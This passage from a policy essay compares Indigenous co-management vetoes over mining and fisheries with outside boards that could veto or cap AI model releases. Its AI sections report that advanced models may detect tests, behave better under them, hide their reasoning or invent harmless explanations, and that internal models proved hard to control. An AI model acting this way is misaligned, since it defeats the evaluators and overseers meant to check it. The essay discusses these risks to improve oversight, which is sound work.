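The case then stalled because ERA's owners disagreed about mining. Rio Tinto had repeatedly said it did not want to mine Jabiluka. Jones (2025), in *Uranium miner to abandon challenge to Jabiluka decision*, reported that the court had cancelled a four-day hearing because Rio Tinto was about to take full ownership. Some minority shareholders had invested in the hope of a mine and resisted the takeover. One, the Singapore businessman Richard Magides, had spent more than A$60 million on ERA shares since 2011,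 according to The Greek Herald's *Federal Court dismisses Richard Magides challenge to Rio Tinto deal*.

Magides's company, Zentree, argued that the 2005 agreement gave the Mirarr no real veto and only required ERA to discuss its plans with them and consider their views. On June 5, 2026, the Federal Court of Australia rejected this reading and approved Rio Tinto's purchase of the remaining shares at 0.2 cents each. The ruling shows that a court regards the agreement as a binding prohibition and that investors must value the deposit accordingly. It did not directly test the veto against a company that had started to dig, because the judge was deciding what the shares were worth.

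At the time of that ruling, ERA's challenge to the lease decision was still pending. Rio Tinto will probably settle or abandon it once it owns all of ERA. It has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the Mirarr, because ERA must restore the Ranger site on their land at a cost of about A$2.4 billion. In 2020 Rio Tinto blew up ancient rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia against the wishes of their traditional owners, and its chief executive lost his job over it. Another dispute over an Aboriginal sacred place could cost the company far more than Jabiluka is worth.

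The veto has lasted more than 20 years, through large changes in the price of uranium. But in that time the mine has not had a controlling owner determined to open it.

### The Haida and the herring

The board that manages Gwaii Haanas has three Haida members and three from the federal government, and they decide by consensus. If they cannot agree, the proposal is on hold while the Haida Nation and Canada try to resolve the disagreement. Both claim ownership of the area, and the 1993 agreement that created the board let them manage it together without settling who owns it.

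The arrangement had a gap for herring. The agreement expanded in 2010 to cover the surrounding sea, but the federal government maintained that the fisheries minister could still open a commercial fishery. The board could agree on objectives for the ecosystem, but the minister could still allow fishing there.

Canada closed the area in 2003 to boats that catch herring for their roe, because there were too few fish. In 2014 the minister reopened it against the advice of the department's staff. Commercial fishermen agreed with the Haida to stay away that year, but in December the minister authorised another season for 2015, although the stock had declined further. The Federal Court of Canada (2015) examined how the department had reached this decision.

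Officials had offered the minister two options, to let boats take 10% or 15% of the herring, but not a closure. Their memo did not mention that staff had earlier wanted to see a lasting recovery before reopening, or that an older method of assessing the stock would have supported keeping it closed. The minister chose 10%, or about 1,800 tonnes. Under the department's policy, boats may fish only if the stock is above a cut-off, and the older and newer methods gave very different estimates of the risk.

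| | Method in use since 2011 | Older method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-off for fishing | 8,491 tonnes | 10,700 tonnes |
| Chance that a catch of 1,800 tonnes would leave the stock below it | 9% | 73% |

The government could reasonably prefer the newer method. But its forecast for the stock ranged from 8,295 to 35,621 tonnes, and the department had admitted that its management strategy seemed to rely on a flawed model. A minister who saw only the memo would not have known how much depended on the choice of method.

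On March 6, 2015, the judge ordered the minister not to open the fishery. He found that fishing could do irreparable harm to the herring and to the Haida, whose culture depends on them. The agreements over Gwaii Haanas also gave the government a stronger duty than usual to accommodate the Haida, and it had failed to consult them meaningfully.

The judge said that none of this gave the Haida a veto, but his order gave them something close to one for a season. The fishery had to stay closed until the season ended, the court heard the full case, officials completed either of two management plans, or the Haida agreed to open it. The government could not reopen it just by consulting the Haida again.

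Little money was at stake. Only two licence holders had chosen to fish around Haida Gwaii, and the judge thought they could probably move to another area at little extra cost. The number was low partly because the fishermen's union had asked its members to stay away. The union distrusted the department's models and shared the Haida's concern about the stock. The judge refused to let an industry group, the B.C. Seafood Alliance, make arguments in the case.

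Peter Lantin, the president of the Haida Nation, called the ruling a step towards rebuilding the herring and earning a reasonable living from them, according to Global News' *Haida Nation win injunction against commercial fishery on Haida Gwaii*. He did not oppose commercial fishing in principle. As in many shared fisheries, the argument was mainly about when to resume fishing and who would bear the risk of resuming too early.

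### Half the salmon in Washington

Washington's tribes have a much stronger legal position. In treaties of the 1850s they gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the settlers. By the 1960s they were catching only a small share of the salmon, and state officers were arresting tribal members for fishing. In 1974 a federal judge, George Boldt, ruled that the treaties entitled the tribes to as much as half of the harvestable salmon that passed their usual fishing places. He also recognised their right to help manage the fishery.

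Non-tribal fishermen defied the ruling by fishing illegally, state courts blocked officials from carrying it out, and for a time the federal court managed much of the fishery itself. The US Supreme Court largely upheld the decision in 1979. According to the Associated Press' *Anglers protest Puget Sound salmon fishing shutdown* (2016), state and tribal officials began to negotiate in 1984 and submitted joint plans for Puget Sound for about 30 years.

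An even split of the catch becomes much harder to accept when salmon are scarce, because enough fish must first survive to breed. If 300,000 salmon return and 200,000 need to reach the spawning grounds, the state and the tribes can catch 50,000 each. If only 210,000 return, a drop of 30%, each side's catch falls by 90%, to 5,000.

The negotiators faced roughly this situation in 2016, when they expected very few coho salmon. The state's fisheries director, Jim Unsworth, walked out of the talks in April. He said the tribes wanted recreational anglers to give up essentially all coho fishing in Puget Sound, according to MyNorthwest's *Relations between Washington tribes, state and fishermen reach historic low point* (2016).

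The tribes described the dispute differently. In Northwest Treaty Tribes' *Tribes, State Unable to Reach Agreement on Puget Sound Fisheries*, a Puyallup Tribe representative said the tribe had proposed a plan that met the federal conservation targets for chinook, another salmon species, in three areas. The plan would have closed some fisheries but left both sides with something to catch. The tribes had already agreed to cut their fishing because of the poor forecast.

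### Why the deadlock closed the fishery

The deadlock kept most people from fishing until the state and tribes agreed because of the Endangered Species Act, although the treaties contain no such rule. Some of Puget Sound's salmon are protected, so fishing there needs federal approval, and the state and the tribes usually obtained a permit together. Their permit expired on April 30, 2016, according to the Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife (2016). The department closed most of the salmon rivers and streams around the Sound to fishing for any species.

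The tribes and the state applied for separate permits. The tribes could get help from the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs and were able to do limited fishing, but the state's application would need public review and probably could not be finished that year, according to the California Sportfishing Protection Alliance, an anglers' group. About 200,000 people in the region had held salmon licences, and one sporting goods shop had already closed.

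Anglers protested, and some saw the tribes' continued fishing as proof that the system was unfair. To the tribes, a closure that stopped everyone equally would have punished them for rejecting a plan they thought would harm the salmon. The state had more reason to compromise because the tribes could keep fishing without an agreement and the anglers could not.

State and tribal leaders ended the deadlock on May 26 by agreeing on the year's seasons, according to the Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Salmon seasons set for Puget Sound* (2016). The closure had lasted less than four weeks, although officials had warned it might last the rest of the fishing year. The two sides and the governor's office also promised to improve how they set seasons, according to ICT's *After long wait treaty tribes and Washington state agree*.

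Neither side could impose its own plan, and the disagreement did not harm the salmon. But the deadlock did little about the causes of their decline. Lorraine Loomis, who chaired the tribes' fisheries commission, stressed that salmon could not thrive while people kept damaging their habitat. A joint decision about fishing gave the tribes no general veto over the roads, farms and housing that were doing that damage.

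### What the vetoes that held had in common

In the successful cases, people who wanted to fish or mine could not get their way just by waiting. They needed a signature at Jabiluka and a permit in Puget Sound. American councils can set a catch limit below the science committee's recommendation without anyone's agreement, but they cannot lawfully exceed it. Only the Haida had to act to prevent fishing, because the minister had already authorised the season. Even there, the judge treated the long closure as the status quo and protected it.

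The refusals also rested on an act of Congress, a contract and the tribes' treaties, none of which the commercial side could rewrite alone. The Haida's agreements with Canada were a weaker basis for refusing, but a court acted on them before the boats went out.

Commercial interests were also divided. Rio Tinto did not want the mine that its minority shareholders wanted, the herring fishermen's union sided with the Haida, and many American fishermen benefit when a depleted stock recovers. This division may be the most important condition, and the one legal drafters can do least about.

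Some failures help to test the pattern.

| Case | What favoured the refusal | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Herring off Vancouver Island, 2015 | A fishing right already proved in court | The season would open unless a judge stopped it, and he did not |
| Red snapper, 2017 | A catch limit with legal force | The federal government let anglers exceed it |
| Gold mine in New South Wales, 2026 | A government order blocking a key part of the site | The minister had not followed the proper process |

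The herring case is the closest comparison, because the same judge heard both cases and the Federal Court of Canada (2015) decided this one a week before the Haida won. Five Nuu-chah-nulth First Nations asked him to stop a commercial season off Vancouver Island. They had already proved a right to catch and sell herring (Indigenous Law Centre, *Ahousaht First Nation v Canada*), so their claim was stronger than the Haida's in this respect. They lost because the judge found no irreparable harm. The department expected more than twice as many herring as its cut-off required (Ng Ariss Fong, *Injunctions*, 2015).

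The department's forecast for Haida Gwaii was also about twice the cut-off, so that figure alone cannot explain the different results. The Haida had evidence of a declining stock and a very uncertain forecast, as well as agreements to manage the area jointly. The union had also asked boats to avoid Haida Gwaii and the central coast, but not the waters off Vancouver Island. This fits the idea that a refusal is stronger when the industry is divided. The results also show that an emergency court order is an unreliable substitute for a veto, since the same First Nations had won one in 2014.

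The gold mine shows that blocking a project by default is not enough. In 2024 Australia's environment minister, Tanya Plibersek, protected an area that mattered to local Aboriginal people, which stopped Regis Resources from building a waste dam for its planned A$1.1 billion mine. Regis said the project was no longer financially viable. In October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australian court overturns gov't block on major gold mine* (2026), a court declared the order invalid because of a serious fault in the process. The court did not decide whether the place deserved protection.

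The Aboriginal people who had wanted the protection could not refuse the mine themselves. They depended on a minister to use her power correctly, and a different minister must now decide again while the state's premier supports the mine. At Jabiluka the Mirarr did not need a minister to act for them, at least while the lease and the contract lasted, but their position after the lease ends will depend much more on the government.

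Procedural mistakes can also defeat a developer. In August 2026 Australia's High Court cancelled an agribusiness's 30-year licence to extract water, partly because the traditional owners had no say, as Australasian Lawyer's *High Court quashes 30-year water extraction licence granted to agribusiness* (2026) reports. A body that wants courts to uphold its refusals therefore has to follow its own procedure carefully.

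The red snapper case challenges the pattern most, because the limit was law and the science committee had done its job. The government department responsible for enforcing the limit decided not to, and the anglers had caught their fish before anyone could get a ruling. A court could have stopped the Jabiluka mine during the years it would have taken to build. A fishing season can be over in weeks, so even a strong legal right may be of little use unless someone can enforce it before fishing starts.

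## Which lessons from co-management carry over to AI?

AI developers can learn more from co-management about procedure than about measurement. A company that needs an outside body's consent to release a model is in much the same position as ERA at Jabiluka, where the mine could not go ahead without a signature. Measurement is harder to carry over, because fishery scientists can state a catch limit in tonnes, while AI researchers have no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. Nobody appears to have directly tested whether these lessons hold for AI, so the case for using them depends on related research and on how similar the two settings are.

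### What researchers have tried so far

*The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) lists five conditions that make a shared resource easier to govern, though few places meet all five. People can monitor the resource cheaply, circumstances change at a moderate pace, the users know one another, outsiders cannot easily join in, and the users support enforcement.

Stern (2011), one of the three, later asked in *Design principles for global commons* whether Ostrom's principles would work for global resources and the risks of new technologies, and concluded that most of them would, with changes. Drawing a boundary around the users makes little sense when there are billions of them. Monitors should be independent of the companies they watch and answer to everyone affected, which is difficult if those companies supply their money and information.

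Researchers who have applied Ostrom's principles to AI have mostly studied things that people want to share. Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom’s Principles to Data Commons Governance*, considered pooled data. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, extended this to computing power, models, knowledge and energy, with examples such as data cooperatives and publicly funded supercomputers. He also named several weaknesses, including members who take without contributing and companies that exaggerate how open they are. His framework is useful for deciding who should have a say, but less useful for deciding when to refuse a release, because people who want to share models could consider an openly published model a success even if a safety board considered it a disaster.

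Ostrom also favoured polycentric governance, in which several partly independent bodies share authority. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that spreading veto points among such bodies makes the system harder to capture, but leaves measuring the results to future work. Authorities can also take conflicting approaches, as the Pentagon and the Commerce Department did toward Anthropic in 2026.

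The closest work to a direct comparison is *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). It collects fifty older ways of checking power, from the football referee to the bank supervisor, and finds that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging for a developer willing to go first. But the researchers chose the examples themselves, mostly from institutions that survived, so the list cannot show how often such rules fail. They accept that every older mechanism breaks down somewhere when applied to AI, and three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

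### Six conditions compared

| Condition | Fish and minerals | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can outsiders see and count the activity? | Mostly, since boats land their catch and a mine is hard to hide | They can see a release, but not training or internal use |
| Do decisions repeat? | Every season, usually with the same stock | Every few months, with a different model |
| Does the outside party have older rights? | Often | Rarely |
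| Can the operator leave? | A boat can, a mine cannot | Partly |
| Are there unbound rivals? | Sometimes, as with Greenland's turbot fleet | Yes, including some abroad |
| Can people undo a mistake? | Often, if the stock recovers | Only if the developer still controls the model |

Trees are easier to monitor than fish, as Dietz and colleagues note, and a model on a private server is probably harder than either. Computing power seemed simple to count, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor stop training runs that use more than a stated amount. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. A threshold on computing power could therefore miss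 very capable models as training becomes more efficient.

Monitors would at least have few companies to watch. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this makes legal oversight of frontier development relatively easy without a huge increase in government capacity. Washington State, by contrast, had to regulate about 200,000 salmon anglers around Puget Sound.

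A fishery board makes repeated decisions, so it can learn from last year's mistakes. An AI board would also make many decisions, but AI models are changing much faster than most fish stocks. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's chief scientist expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss is between about 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's models would have taken 11 months to cross that range at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. For comparison, Larkfield's board had 28 days to review a single model. The new rate comes from less than a year of data, so it may not last.

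Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking time keeps growing relative to building time, the company may be training new models before anyone has resolved the questions about the last one.

The Haida, the Mirarr and Washington's tribes had claims to the land or the fish before they agreed to share authority, and they could fall back on those claims in a dispute. The public has no comparable claim to fall back on with AI, and an AI safety board usually gets its power from the company it is supposed to restrain. OpenAI's nonprofit is a partial exception because it existed before the business did and charity law already governed its assets, which helps explain why two attorneys general could obtain terms for the restructuring.

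A mining company can't move a uranium deposit, but an AI developer facing a costly refusal could withdraw from the agreement, restructure or move its work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that cloud providers, insurers and investors make outside supervision a condition of doing business with developers. This might work because developers depend heavily on their suppliers. By one estimate they cite, Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. But suppliers earn more when developers train and sell more, and Amazon and Google, which both supply Anthropic, also own shares in it.

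Rivals that are not bound by a shared veto are a more serious problem. Hours after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher named Marks, who said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Developers could sign an agreement that takes effect only when enough of them have joined, as many treaties do. This would protect the first to sign from being the only one bound, but it would not bind developers that never sign.

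### When nobody can reverse a release

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the company publishes the weights instead, anyone can remove the safeguards and keep using the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a supervisor then has no company to work inside.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. Releasing now earns $100 million with a 1% chance of $5 billion in harm, and repairing the model first earns $80 million with a 0.1% chance of the same harm. Suppose a company hosting the model could notice trouble and withdraw the model in time to prevent four fifths of the harm. The table shows earnings minus expected harm, in millions of dollars.

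| | Release now | Repair, then release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted model | 90 | 79 |
| Published weights | 50 | 75 |

A board could reasonably approve the hosted release immediately but refuse to publish the same model's weights. If withdrawal would prevent less than about 56% of the harm, the board should ask for the repair in both cases.

The default outcome matters most for published weights, because a wrong approval is permanent, while a company can ask again after a wrong refusal. Since a single approval is enough, the company also has a reason to keep asking until it finds a sympathetic or tired board. The five-year wait after a refusal in Australia's land rights law would be far too long for AI, but a board could require new safety evidence before it reconsidered.

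A board deciding whether to release a model's weights would also have to look further ahead than it does for a hosted model. It should consider what people might do with the model over several years, including after they have improved it. Stern describes a similar problem with carbon dioxide, which affects the climate for centuries. Some researchers responded by proposing limits on total emissions over about 40 years instead of a target for a single year.

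### Models that stay inside the company

A veto over release does not cover models that a company never releases, and these may now be the most dangerous ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report from November, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. One unreleased Claude model had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

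The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's own figures support part of their account. The chart Kaplan published in December includes three internal models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

People inside and outside the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some think the companies could sell products built on such a model without giving customers the model itself. A board with a veto over releases would need to know whether selling those products counts as a release. If it does not, the company could earn money from a model that the board had vetoed or never reviewed.

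Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. It had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but this does not address the concern about internal use.

American fishery managers face a similar problem with fish that boats catch and throw back dead. Their catch limits are supposed to include these fish, because killing them shrinks the stock even if nobody sells them. A limit on AI could likewise apply when the company first uses a model. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, moves in this direction by asking developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses the next generation of models, on how to evaluate them.

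The board could not review every experiment. Anthropic said it routinely trains many exploratory models it does not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It counted Model 2 among these, even though its staff used the model "heavily" for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data. A workable rule would let researchers test a new model in isolation but require the board's consent before the company used it for ordinary work. Embedded evaluators would have to check that the company obeyed the rule, since outsiders cannot see internal use.

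### A scientific ceiling for AI

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, gave an expert panel the kind of power that a science committee has over an American fishery council. The panel would set a ceiling on capability, and Larkfield could build and use any model beneath it.

| Fishery step | Counterpart at Larkfield | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientists estimate the overfishing limit | The panel estimates where safeguards stop being reliable | An agreed unit, and experience linking it to harm |
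| The science committee sets a lower ceiling | The panel subtracts a margin for uncertainty | A sound way to calculate the margin |
| The council chooses a catch limit | Larkfield chooses which models to build and use | Nothing essential |
| Officials count the catch | Evaluators test every model, including internal ones | A test that the model cannot detect or cheat |
| New surveys correct the limit | Tests and incidents correct the ceiling | Enough experience, soon enough |

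The third step makes the arrangement attractive. The panel's experts would decide how much risk is too much, without having to judge Larkfield's products or plans. Larkfield could then do what it chose within that limit without asking permission each time.

The missing unit becomes a problem when the panel calculates a ceiling. Suppose the panel thinks Larkfield's safeguards stop being reliable at a capability score of 160. With the same uncertainty and accepted risk as before, the west coast fishery formula reduces that limit by about 8.7%, to a ceiling of 146, so a model that scores 142 may go ahead. But the zero point on a capability scale is arbitrary. If its designers had added 100 points to every score, the limit would be 260 and the ceiling about 238. The same model would score 242 and exceed the ceiling. Fishery scientists avoid this problem because zero tonnes always means no fish.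 The panel could subtract a fixed number of points instead, but it would have to choose that number largely by judgement.

Loss has a true zero but is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 140, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 140, their average losses per piece are 1.4 and 1.0. The second model looks better and would reach a shared limit sooner. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also have to use the same test passage and keep it out of their training data.

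Even with a fair common measure of loss, the panel would be unsure where to put the ceiling. Pachocki expects new capabilities in the range he identifies, but says he does not know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. Fishery scientists also make large errors, but they know what they are trying to prevent.

The panel could limit risk directly. For example, it could allow Larkfield a total accident risk of 0.5% a year, to use on one ambitious model or divide among several safer ones. But in the earlier example, Larkfield estimated the model's risk at 0.4% and the evaluators estimated it at 1%, so they would disagree about whether the model met the limit.

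Experience would settle such a disagreement very slowly. The chance of ten years without an accident is 95% if the true risk is 0.5% a year, and still 82% if the risk is four times as high. The panel would therefore have to learn mainly from near misses, such as a model that got out of its test environment but did no harm.

The collapse of Canada's northern cod shows what can happen when officials rely too much on one estimate. In the 1980s, scientists thought the stock was recovering, and the government allowed generous catches. The scientists relied on catches by offshore boats and treated distinct cod populations as one. Fishermen near the coast were catching smaller and smaller fish and doubted the estimates, according to Dietz and colleagues. An AI panel would also need to hear from employees and customers who notice odd behaviour, even when the official test results look good.

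### How the comparison could mislead

A fishery board can reduce its uncertainty by surveying more of the sea, because fish do not try to mislead the people counting them. Advanced AI models, however, may recognise a test and behave better during it, and Mills reports that the strongest internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a harmless explanation for it. An AI panel could run many more tests and still get the wrong answer if the model recognised them all. A precise-looking ceiling might then make everyone less careful than they would be without one.

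AI also differs in who bears the harm. In the local cases Ostrom studied, people who overused a resource generally suffered when it declined. Stern argues that this is much less true of global problems, where most of the harm can fall on people far away or not yet born. An AI accident could hurt millions of people who had no part in building the model. Developers therefore have less reason than fishermen to support a strict limit, although their leaders share the fishermen's wish for limits on everyone else.

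The comparison may also make the choice seem narrower than it is. Nadasdy found that Kluane elders could influence a sheep count more easily than they could question whether people should manage sheep that way. A board that discusses only scores and thresholds would similarly have trouble asking whether Larkfield should build such models at all.

These are good reasons to distrust a numerical ceiling for AI, but weaker reasons to avoid copying the rules on defaults, funding and enforcement, because much of the value of those rules does not depend on measuring the danger precisely.

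### Rules worth copying

The easiest rule to copy is a default, which sets what happens when one party does nothing. The Nunavut board's harvest decision takes effect if the minister does not reject it by the deadline, and ERA could not mine if the Mirarr said nothing. An AI company could likewise agree not to put a model into ordinary use without the outside body's signature. This would stop the company from settling a disagreement by deploying the model first, though it would not improve the body's judgement.

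Funding is harder to get right. The Canadian government pays for the Nunavut board and approves its budget, and Meta can decide what to give its Oversight Board after 2028. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating developers pay into a common fund, which an independent body would administer. No single developer could then cut off funding to an evaluator that had angered it. The developers together could still let the fund shrink, so their agreement should set contributions several years in advance.

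Rules are also easier to enforce if the people they bind believe in them. Dietz and colleagues compared two fisheries in Maine. Lobster fishermen had helped shape their rules and mostly obeyed them. For cod and similar fish, officials imposed rules based on scientific models the fishermen did not trust, and compliance was lower. The lobster rules seem to have prevented a collapse, though they probably do not explain the later boom in lobsters. An AI panel should therefore take Kaplan's objections to loss as a measure seriously, even if it suspects that they serve Anthropic's interests, because engineers who think a measure is meaningless are more likely to work around it.

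Enforcement should start with smaller steps than a ban. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor take a concern first to a named senior person at the company, then to its board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. After these stages, the supervisor could stop a training run, a release or the use of AI agents outside a secure test environment. The researchers warn that a supervisor may never use its strongest power. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023 but never used its most drastic measure.

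The co-management cases also suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. It would have helped in the red snapper case, where the extra season ended before a court could rule.
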